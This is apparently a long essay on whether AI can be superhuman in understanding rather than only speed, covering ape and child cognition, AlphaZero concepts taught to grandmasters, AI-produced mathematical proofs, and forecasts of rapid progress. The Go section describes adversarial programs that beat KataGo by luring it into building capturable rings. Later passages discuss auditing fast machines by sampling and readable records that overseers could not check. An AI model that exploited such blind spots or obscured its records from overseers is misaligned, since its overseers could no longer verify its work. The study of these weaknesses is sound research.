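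The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares culture to a ratchet, because each generation keeps earlier improvements and adds its own. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and tools. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, they got about 74% right, roughly twice the apes' score. This suggests that children start out better at learning from others and develop much of their advantage in other areas later.

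But even social learning seems to need more capacity than apes have. In a study that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned by imitation to open a puzzle box when the solution had one or two stages, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the three-stage solution. Imitation is also more demanding than practising alone because the learner can't choose the pace.

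Another study compared a two-year-old child with a bonobo who had similar experience of language. Both had learned from an early age to use a keyboard of symbols and to follow spoken English. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood more than he could say. He could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", but had trouble when asked to give someone two things. This is only one child and one bonobo, but it suggests that an ape raised in human culture doesn't develop a human mind.

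Culture probably explains what humanity has achieved better than it explains what one person can learn. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can write things down. Yudkowsky accepts that the more we credit population size and writing for inventions such as nuclear weapons, the less we can credit individual brains. But he replies that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could copy skills directly into one another's brains. The effects of brains and culture seem to multiply, so it may make little sense to ask how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees each one explains.

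### Whether there could be another jump

If better algorithms caused the gap, evolution found them by trial and error in a few million years, and engineers might find more. If scale caused it, tripling the number of neurons made an enormous difference, and machines can grow by much more than a factor of three. But the next tripling might only speed up learning. Remembering four items instead of three reveals a new kind of pattern, and it isn't clear that remembering forty instead of thirty would.

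The space hierarchy theorem in complexity theory partly supports those who expect further jumps. Roughly, it shows that computers with substantially more memory, relative to the size of the input, can always solve some problems that computers with less memory can't. So there is no amount of memory beyond which more is useless. But the theorem applies to all the memory a computer can use, and people can add to theirs with paper. It also doesn't show that the extra problems are important.

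The analogy is weakest if our ancestors crossed a threshold that nobody can cross again. Universality would be such a threshold, and the ability to pass on knowledge might be another. Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge but keeps only part of what it inherits. If it keeps half, the total levels off at 2 units. If it keeps 90%, the total levels off at 10, and if it keeps 99%, at 100. If it keeps everything, knowledge grows forever, and better memory can't improve on that. A society with libraries may already be close to this point, and if so, it already has most of the benefit of passing on knowledge.

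Yudkowsky doubts that we are so far along. He asks why the printing press seemed to bring even greater gains than speech if speech was the decisive step. In the example above, each reduction in losses does more than the last until no losses remain, so the press could have mattered more than speech and still have been one of the last big improvements. But people still have to learn what libraries store, whereas copying a trained AI also copies what it has learned.

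He finds it hard to believe that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold, especially when we can't rewrite our own minds or run long chains of thought without mistakes. This seems reasonable, but it is an argument about what to expect when we have no evidence. The gap between apes and humans shows that at least one large jump was possible, and we have no other example to help us judge how common such jumps are.

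### Brain size and memory among people

If brain size mattered as much within our species as it seems to between species, people with large brains would be far more intelligent than others. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, so differences in one account for about 9% of the variation in the other. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24, or about 6% of the variation. Even this weaker correlation may not be entirely causal, since a child who eats well may grow a larger brain and also do better at school.

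Yudkowsky adds that the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many of his colleagues considered the cleverest person they knew, doesn't seem to have had a brain even twice the average size. A brain 25% larger than average can't be enough for superintelligence, because some people have brains that large and aren't superintelligent.

Neuron counts vary more between people than brain volumes do. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports three studies in which some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. In one, the counts ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion. Some of this variation is probably measurement error, since the averages in the three studies ranged from 10.2 to 21 billion. But if real differences are anywhere near this large, doubling the number of neurons doesn't by itself produce a different kind of mind. Cantlon and Piantadosi say their theory is about differences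 between species, so this doesn't refute it, but it does make it harder to predict what happens when someone makes a machine three times larger.

Working memory has a clearer effect on what a person can do. The sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" is grammatical, but most people can't follow it. It means the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed. Adults also make simpler analogies when they have to remember other things at the same time, matching objects by how they look rather than how they are related.

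The effect is larger in children. According to research that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite, children can handle a relation between two things at about age two, three things at age five, and four things at about age eleven. Between the ages of three and five, children learn that someone else can believe something false. How many relations a child can handle explains 80% of the age-related differences in performance on tests of this understanding.

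So modest differences in memory can determine which problems someone can solve, at least without help. But the sentence about the senator becomes easy once it is split into three short ones, because the idea itself isn't difficult. A listener with a better memory would only have understood it sooner. Such evidence supports the possibility of minds that are superhuman in practice much better than the possibility of minds that are superhuman in understanding.

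### Are people barely smart enough for civilisation?

Bostrom suggests that we are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation. The argument is that intelligence increased slowly over millions of years, and civilisation appeared almost as soon as some of our ancestors were clever enough to build it. If they had needed to be cleverer, it would have appeared later. So we are probably near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were also close to the maximum possible.

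But civilisation did not appear at once. *Storage of Information and Its Implications for Human Development* reports beads, ochre and other cultural objects from as long as 300,000 years ago. They became much more common about 50,000 years ago, perhaps because people were living closer together. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* finds that the marks hunter-gatherers made in Central Europe could carry a similar amount of information to the earliest forerunners of writing in Mesopotamia, though later Mesopotamian signs could carry more. If people could already make such signs 40,000 years ago, they took about 35,000 years to start using similar ones in cities.

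A mutation with a 3% advantage can spread through a large population in 35,000 years, so people could have evolved to be somewhat cleverer before farming began. But farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. A change in climate, or in how many people lived together, explains this much better than the same mental improvement in each place.

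If civilisation depended on culture as well as ability, our ancestors may have been more than clever enough to build it long before they did. It is then doubtful that we have only the minimum intelligence civilisation requires. We can still make the weaker claim that evolution never selected anyone for skill at physics or programming, so we have no reason to think we are near the limit at either. Greater ability than ours is therefore probably possible, but we can't tell from this how much greater.

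### Many minds against one better mind

The importance of culture suggests that many ordinary minds working together might be able to do anything a better mind could, if they communicated well enough. Kasparov's 1999 chess win against the World Team looks like evidence against this, though the game took him four months and, he said, more effort than he had ever spent before.

But Kasparov could read the crowd's discussion forum, as Yudkowsky later learned. He had the crowd's best analysis as well as his own ideas, so the game doesn't show that he would have won without it.

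Even without the forum, the result would be hard to apply to machines. Few of the voters could have added much to the analysis, but Yudkowsky notes that AIs could all have the best player's skill and send half-finished analyses directly to one another. 5,000 Kasparovs might well beat one Kasparov, and they might also beat a somewhat better player.

Science provides a larger but messier comparison. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one participant said he had used four lists of important advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed problems of organisation, because researchers can't read or even hear about most of what others discover. But the people who compile such lists may include only a limited number of great discoveries per decade, however many were made.

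Another participant thought that the easy discoveries had run out. He had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments mostly involved putting a sheet on a surface and attaching wires. Within a few years, a publishable result could require stacking two sheets with a layer of another material between them, wiring them without letting them touch, and then destroying the surface underneath.

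These explanations have different consequences for a better mind. If scientists are held back mainly because they can't absorb all of one another's work, a single mind that could would have a large advantage over them. If the remaining discoveries are just harder, that mind would still have to do the same kinds of experiments, though it might need fewer of them.

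## What machines that outperform people have shown

Machines already beat every person at some tasks that people have practised for centuries, so we can examine how they do it. A machine may win just by doing more of what people do. For example, the AI that out-argued elite debaters lost its lead when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. A machine may also have ideas that people lack. If people can learn those ideas, the machine is ahead of us but not superhuman in understanding.

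### Search and judgement in board games

Chess programs combine search, which works through possible moves and replies, with judgement. Judgement estimates, without looking further ahead, which moves are promising and which side is better off. People wrote the rules that early programs used for judgement. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned its judgement by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses both to choose which lines of play to explore.

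Good judgement can replace a great deal of search. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much extra training can replace search during play in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained many small versions of AlphaZero on boards of up to nine by nine. A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search.

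Training can replace search largely because it stores the results of earlier searches. AlphaZero's network learns to predict which moves its own search will rank highest. The moves it suggests without searching therefore partly summarise millions of past searches, much as a grandmaster's intuition partly summarises years of study.

Some later chess programs choose moves without looking ahead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes one, a network that learned to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the network had 270 million parameters and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess. That is grandmaster level against people, but the network was weaker than Stockfish, and it is unclear whether a larger one would catch up.

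Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, has networks that play even better without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) rates one of them, which has only 15 layers, at grandmaster level. One piece of evidence is that it won five straight games against a player rated just over 2100, but that would be unremarkable for many players below grandmaster level.

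These networks complicate the argument from serial depth. A grandmaster may think for ten minutes about a move that such a network chooses in a single pass. So excellent chess needs few sequential steps per move if the player has already been through a very long training computation. However, the strongest programs still search. In April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on the scale that compares computers with one another, which is different from Lichess's.

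More search doesn't always make up for worse judgement. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Hex on a larger board, a trained network with search beat the same network without search in 81 to 99.6% of games. But a program with explicit rules of thumb won every game against the network, both when neither searched and when both did.

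Judgement can also capture facts that search tends to miss. In chess, a *fortress* is a defence that the stronger side can never break down. A program that relies on search may evaluate such a position as winning because it has extra pieces and the lines it examines are too short to show that it will never make progress. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example of a network finding the only move that reaches a fortress and correctly evaluating the position as a draw. But people already knew about fortresses. To find out whether networks have learned ideas that people lack, researchers have to look inside them.

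### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Much of what AlphaZero learned about chess was already known to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the activity of its network, although it was trained without human games. This fits Minsky's suggestion that very different minds will share some basic ideas.

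Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the ideas we don't share. The 2023 preprint of their study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the method in more detail:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions probably depend on something AlphaZero learned late in its training.
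2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers along which the chosen line scored higher throughout. They treated each such direction as a possible concept.
3. They checked whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples and use it in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
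4. They compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on as many from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts remained. The researchers then recruited four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved puzzles that called for three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuation for each puzzle, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

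The preprint reports the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, chance would produce a gap this large only a few times in a hundred. But nobody knows whether the two sets were equally hard. The weaker network learned a concept faster from positions that illustrated it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters, however, had no comparison group, so they may just have got used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play.

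Their comments suggest they learned more than this. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on the natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the natural square. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and explained that White could later attack the advanced pawn. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and solved two of four new ones afterwards. The teaching failed for another concept. A player who had found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards, because AlphaZero had ignored a lost pawn to gain space.

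Most of the new concepts seem to combine familiar ones in unfamiliar ways. AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to how many pieces it has and more to how active they are, and it switches readily between the two sides of the board. Schut and colleagues think human players learn rules about what matters in each kind of position, and that these rules stop them from considering some good plans. If so, AlphaZero is ahead of us here mainly because it is better at selecting when to apply ideas we already have.

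The study is reasonable evidence that people can learn some of the concepts a superhuman machine uses, but almost no evidence that they can learn all of them, because the method discarded every concept that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples. Many of the discarded candidates probably applied to only one position, so they were useless to anybody. But if AlphaZero uses a concept that no human could learn, it is likely to be among those the grandmasters never saw.

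### What people learned from Go programs, and what the programs missed

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. In "Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty" (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a later program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades but improved clearly after AlphaGo. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these were better than earlier novel moves.

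So a whole profession can learn from superhuman machines. Some of the improvement may be memorised openings, and because the grader was a Go program, anyone who copied programs would score higher. Professionals still lose to the best programs, perhaps because the programs search more or perhaps because they use ideas that nobody has learned yet. We can't tell which from the data.

The best programs also have a surprising weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they didn't play Go well. Their main method was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late.

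People can use the trick themselves. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and co-author, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo without computer help. Wang and colleagues found that the attack also worked on other superhuman programs, and that KataGo remained vulnerable after training against it. "Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" (Tom Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three.

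A club player can usually tell that a ring of stones is in danger, because the rule for capturing a group is the same whatever its shape. KataGo seems to have learned something that works for nearly all the shapes in normal games but fails for rings. This supports the claim that machines use algorithms unlike ours, but it also shows that a machine can win nearly always without understanding everything we do. Deutsch could reasonably say that KataGo has only a pattern where people have an explanation. He could add that a machine discovered the trick for beating KataGo and people then learned it.

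KataGo is still superhuman against anyone who plays normally, but we can't infer from this that it would beat someone who had looked for its weaknesses. In science or war, opponents and circumstances are often less favorable than in an ordinary game of Go.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematics is a better place than chess to look for ideas that people can't follow, because mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, while chess players mostly want to win.

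AIs became much better at mathematics in 2026. In September the research organisation Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test saturated. The people who wrote those problems already knew the answers, but Epoch also has a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved only two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

The same month, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to its proof, the Navier–Stokes equations allow a smooth fluid flow in three dimensions to break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

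International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 copies of a model first spent about 50 hours on a related problem, and that about 10,000 copies then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. Another model took 17 hours to translate the result into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

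The copies each produced about 13 million tokens, at roughly 41 a second, for a total of about 130 billion. One person talking nonstop would need more than 1,600 years to say as much as all the copies together, by the estimate Griffiths used for GPT-3's training text. Much of the achievement may have come from the speed and number of the copies. They also had some human direction, since *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that mathematicians at OpenAI were in charge of them.

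Human mathematicians weren't far behind. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, said everyone agreed that this would be the next famous problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, were getting close to a solution with the help of AI tools. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI had been tipped off about their approach, while OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Either way, the system was superhuman in practice because it did in four days what specialists had not managed in years, though we can't conclude that they would never have succeeded.

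James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had so far been very difficult to get any human understanding from the 166-page proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that it "is not written for humans" and doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could still help the field after serious rewriting.

One reason for the difficulty may be that the text doesn't match the computer-checked proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found the mismatch when it compared the paper with the Lean code. Hansen believes the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the team is right, mathematicians have spent weeks on a text that no computer has verified. Their trouble with it is weak evidence that the ideas are too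 hard for people to understand, since a badly written account of a simple idea can be just as hard to follow.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their own 79-page proof about the same equations. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody outside their team had checked it at the time.

### Hundreds of unverified results

OpenAI gave an unnamed model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October it released 722 manuscripts the model had written, sorted into 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so if most of the results are correct, no group of people could match the model's pace.

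Nobody knows yet how many of the proofs are correct. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), only about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an independent advisory group confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group hasn't endorsed them.

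OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one copy of the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. These papers, too, are hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

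Two of OpenAI's claims bear directly on how much hard problems limit a better mind. Later in October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which concerns the problem of satisfying many conditions that each involve three true-or-false variables. Under the hypothesis, each added variable multiplies the running time of even the best method by at least some fixed factor greater than one. If the hypothesis is false, that factor can be as close to one as we like. For example, some method's running time would double only with every hundred added variables, though it might be too slow to use even on small problems.

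The other claim, a proof of the *Unique Games Conjecture* among the 722 manuscripts, supports the opposite conclusion. If the conjecture is true and P differs from NP, then for a wide range of problems no fast method can guarantee a better approximation than a standard method people already have. Experts had only begun to assess these results, so it is too early to change one's mind about either limit because of them.

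OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is even harder to assess. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory has a sound mathematical basis, but the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is correct.

### A proof that its author doesn't fully understand

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from the usual estimate. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

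The evidence that the proof is correct is very good. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

- The statement at the top is the real Riemann Hypothesis, in a form that experts had already approved.
- Dozens of people ran the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement.
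- Several independent programs accepted every step.

According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps of the proof. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in those parts, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

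The ideas may nevertheless be mostly familiar to specialists. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese report on Alpöge's note, says that the breakthrough came from combining several existing techniques, and that Claude suggested important ideas for combining them. Alpöge had trouble because some of the techniques were outside his field. If so, the proof resembles AlphaZero's concepts, and a machine that knew every field well had an advantage over people who each know one or two. But this is an early, second-hand account of a proof that few people have studied.

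The length of the code doesn't show that the proof is beyond us either. A person who checked one line a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 145 years. A few hundred people could finish within a year, but each would see only a small part. Similarly, about a hundred mathematicians took decades to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large branch of algebra. Their articles run to more than 10,000 pages, and few if any people have read them all.

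Lean code also spells out steps that a mathematician would skip, and a machine with no need to be brief may produce a roundabout proof. As Boolos's example shows, a proof that is hopelessly long in one set of concepts can take a page in another. Alpöge hopes to turn the Lean proof into something people can read, and we will learn much more about its ideas by seeing whether he succeeds.

### How to test for ideas that people cannot learn

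AlphaZero, KataGo and this year's mathematical systems are superhuman in practice, although KataGo isn't against opponents who know its weakness and many of the mathematical claims remain unverified. None of these systems is superhuman in principle, because the patient clerk could carry out all of their computations. Nobody has shown that any of them is superhuman in understanding, and so far nobody has run an experiment that could show it. In chess, such an experiment might go as follows:

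1. Take a network that plays much better than any person without searching, so that extra calculation can't explain its advantage.
2. Find concepts that contribute to its strength. Keep those that another strong network can learn and use in new positions, even if weaker networks can't.
3. Let talented players, including children, study each concept for several years. They can use any explanations, exercises and conversations that the machines can provide. A comparison group spends the same time on ordinary training.
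4. Test both groups on new positions without notes, and then again with paper and as many days as they want.

If the players who studied the concept did better only with paper and extra days, the concept would exceed human working memory but not human understanding. If they did no better than the comparison group even with those aids, while the other network used the concept easily, the machine would probably be superhuman in understanding.

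Defenders of universality could still blame people's failures on bad teaching. The researchers could partly answer this by training networks of many sizes. Suppose networks below a certain size never learned some of the concepts, however long they trained, and people failed on the same concepts but learned the rest. A lack of capacity would then explain people's failures better than bad teaching.

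Mathematics may provide a similar test. If, in ten years, number theorists can use the new steps in the Riemann proof to prove other theorems at a blackboard, then Claude will have been ahead of them for a while, as AlphaGo was ahead of Go professionals. If machines keep using those steps to prove new theorems and no person can, even after years of explanation, that will be strong evidence against Deutsch's view.

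## What each view implies for forecasts of superintelligence

Some forecasters expect superintelligence in less than the ten years it may take to find out whether number theorists can learn the new steps in the Riemann proof. Many of their forecasts don't depend on the answer, because machines that only matched human experts, but thought faster and ran in many copies, could change the world a great deal without having any idea that people couldn't grasp.

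AISafety.info compares such a system to "a hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses in various fields", but adds that it couldn't solve every problem. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes one in more detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks. It thinks at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies, so he calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

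A million copies of one AI model, each running at ten times human speed, would do as much thinking as 10 million people. UNESCO counted roughly 9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. The comparison probably overstates what the machines would add, because the copies may produce the same ideas and miss the same things.

Deutsch wrote in *The Beginning of Infinity* that he saw no reason to single out AI as a "mould-breaking technology", since there are already billions of humans. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* argues in reply that speed, easy copying and shared goals would be transformative by themselves. Deutsch is right that one more person changes little, but few of those billions do research, and a company could put all the copies of a trained AI to work on one problem at once.

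When someone on LessWrong asked whether people could ever be unable to grasp an AI's ideas, someone replied that this doesn't matter for AI risk or any other practical purpose. That seems right for the risk that machines overpower us, since people can lose to an opponent that is merely faster and better organised. It is less convincing for other practical purposes, because we may need to check what the machines produce.

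### Forecasts that need a gain in quality

Some forecasters expect AI to gain overwhelming strategic superiority. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a strong advantage in one or two respects may be enough for this. Yudkowsky and Soares list speed and copying as advantages before they discuss quality. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. The conquistadors owed much of their success to smallpox and many thousands of local allies, so they aren't a very good example of intellectual superiority.

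If machines surpass humans only in speed and number, their owner's power depends largely on the number of chips. A rival with half as many chips can run half as many genius-level AIs. So anyone who predicts that one system on modest hardware will overpower everybody else, including people with their own AIs, has to assume that the system gets much better thinking out of each chip.

Technology that nobody can foresee doesn't require qualitatively smarter minds. Yudkowsky points out that our technology would have seemed like magic in the eleventh century, because nobody then had imagined it. He thinks the main difference between that century and ours is time, in which discoveries could build on one another. A fast enough civilisation of ordinary minds could therefore surprise us just as much. We need to assume better minds only if we expect technology that people couldn't understand even after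 seeing it. Yudkowsky accepts that people seem able to understand every future technology they can now imagine. This is weak evidence that they could understand all future technology, because they could hardly have imagined the kinds they can't understand.

Whether people could check the results depends on whether machines become better thinkers or only faster ones.

### An explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence

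In 1996 Yudkowsky described a simple way in which computer progress could keep accelerating. Suppose computers double in speed every two years while people do the research, and then AIs running on those computers take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 4, speed would become infinite after four years.

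The laws of physics would stop this long before four years were up. Hutter argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that even if it did happen, it would be an explosion of speed and not necessarily of intelligence. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a player who already had a perfect strategy would play no better after becoming a million times faster. Extra computers might also run more minds without making any single mind more intelligent.

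By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer expected faster chips to matter much, partly because new chip factories take so long to build. Hutter, by contrast, thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with the better algorithms that Yudkowsky emphasizes.

Hutter argues that if intelligence has a ceiling and humans are not far below it, people watching from outside could record what fast machines do and follow it in slow motion. He doubts that humans are that close to it, but can't rule it out.

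One person following a year of a machine's thought in slow motion would need a thousand years if the machine ran a thousand times faster than a human. But people could pick a few hours of the machine's work at random and examine them closely, much as auditors do with a company's accounts. This would fail if the machine's ideas were beyond human understanding, because people couldn't understand the samples either.

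Hutter also suggests that a very advanced machine society might look like random noise from outside, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. This holds only for someone who can't decompress it. People still in charge of the machines could require them to keep readable records, though they might not be able to tell whether the records were accurate.

### Amdahl's law for research

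Even infinitely fast thought doesn't make research infinitely fast. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers with many processors, which save no time on the parts of a program that only one processor can do. If a share f of a project's time can't be hurried, and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster.

Suppose a research project takes ten years, and the researchers spend two of them waiting for experiments. If they think ten times faster, the other eight years shrink to 0.8 and the project takes 2.8 years. If they think 100 times faster, it takes 2.08 years. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the two years of waiting, so it can't make the project more than five times faster.

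| Share of time spent waiting | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Better judgement can raise this limit, whereas speed only brings a project closer to it. If the researchers chose their experiments well enough to cut the two years of waiting to six months, the project could become up to 20 times faster. This is probably the most important way a forecast of rapid progress can depend on quality. It requires only a better sense of which experiment to do next, not ideas that people couldn't grasp.

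The law also applies only to one project at a time. With enough laboratories, a country of geniuses could start a thousand projects at once and have a thousand results after two years. So progress could be fast on average even though nobody could finish any particular cure in less than two years.

### Slow instruments

Yudkowsky considers the same problem in a series of objections and replies:

1. Devices that observe or move things improve more slowly than computers do, so fast researchers would soon spend most of their time waiting for them.
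2. But human brains can't speed up, so until now there has been little reason to build faster instruments. Most laboratories close overnight so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers are what limits them. If instruments become the main obstacle, people or AIs will invest in better ones.
3. Even so, it takes longer to build an instrument than to rewrite an algorithm, so the need for new instruments could delay an AI that is improving itself.
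4. Thought alone may remove some of these delays. If an AI could predict the shape into which a protein folds, it could order custom proteins from existing laboratories and use them to build much faster tools.

Yudkowsky concludes that we should imagine a fast civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection. It would do everything it could to get faster tools, so the wait for them might be short for us, even if it was very long for the civilisation.

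The argument about laboratories closing overnight is weaker than it looks, because many laboratories that look idle still have experiments running. Bacteria, for example, keep growing while the researchers sleep.

The last step has also had a partial test. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most single proteins very accurately. Yudkowsky had thought that molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon after a solution to this problem, but six years later nobody has it. He could fairly reply that no superintelligence has tried, and that designing a working machine out of proteins is much harder than predicting the shape of one. If so, most of the difficulty lies in the design step, which he passed over quickly and which may well need many experiments.

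### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei borrows an idea from economics to think about these limits. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. In the same way, he thinks we should ask how much more intelligence would help with a given task, and how soon. He calls this the *marginal returns to intelligence* and lists five things that can limit them:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
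- missing data, as in particle physics, where there are many theories and few measurements to choose between them
- chaotic or very complex systems
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

He nevertheless expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks these discoveries could come ten times as often, because a few unusually able people make most of them, often with small budgets. Some also come much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

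The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew of thousands of other oddities in bacteria, most of which have led to nothing so far. A more intelligent researcher might have recognized the useful one sooner, or might still have had to test a great many of them.

By Amdahl's formula, thinking 100 times faster makes a project ten times faster only if no more than about 9% of its time is spent waiting. Many biology projects probably don't meet this condition, since experiments on animals can take months and studies of people can take years. Amodei's forecast therefore also depends on running many projects at once, choosing better experiments, or both, and he expects both.

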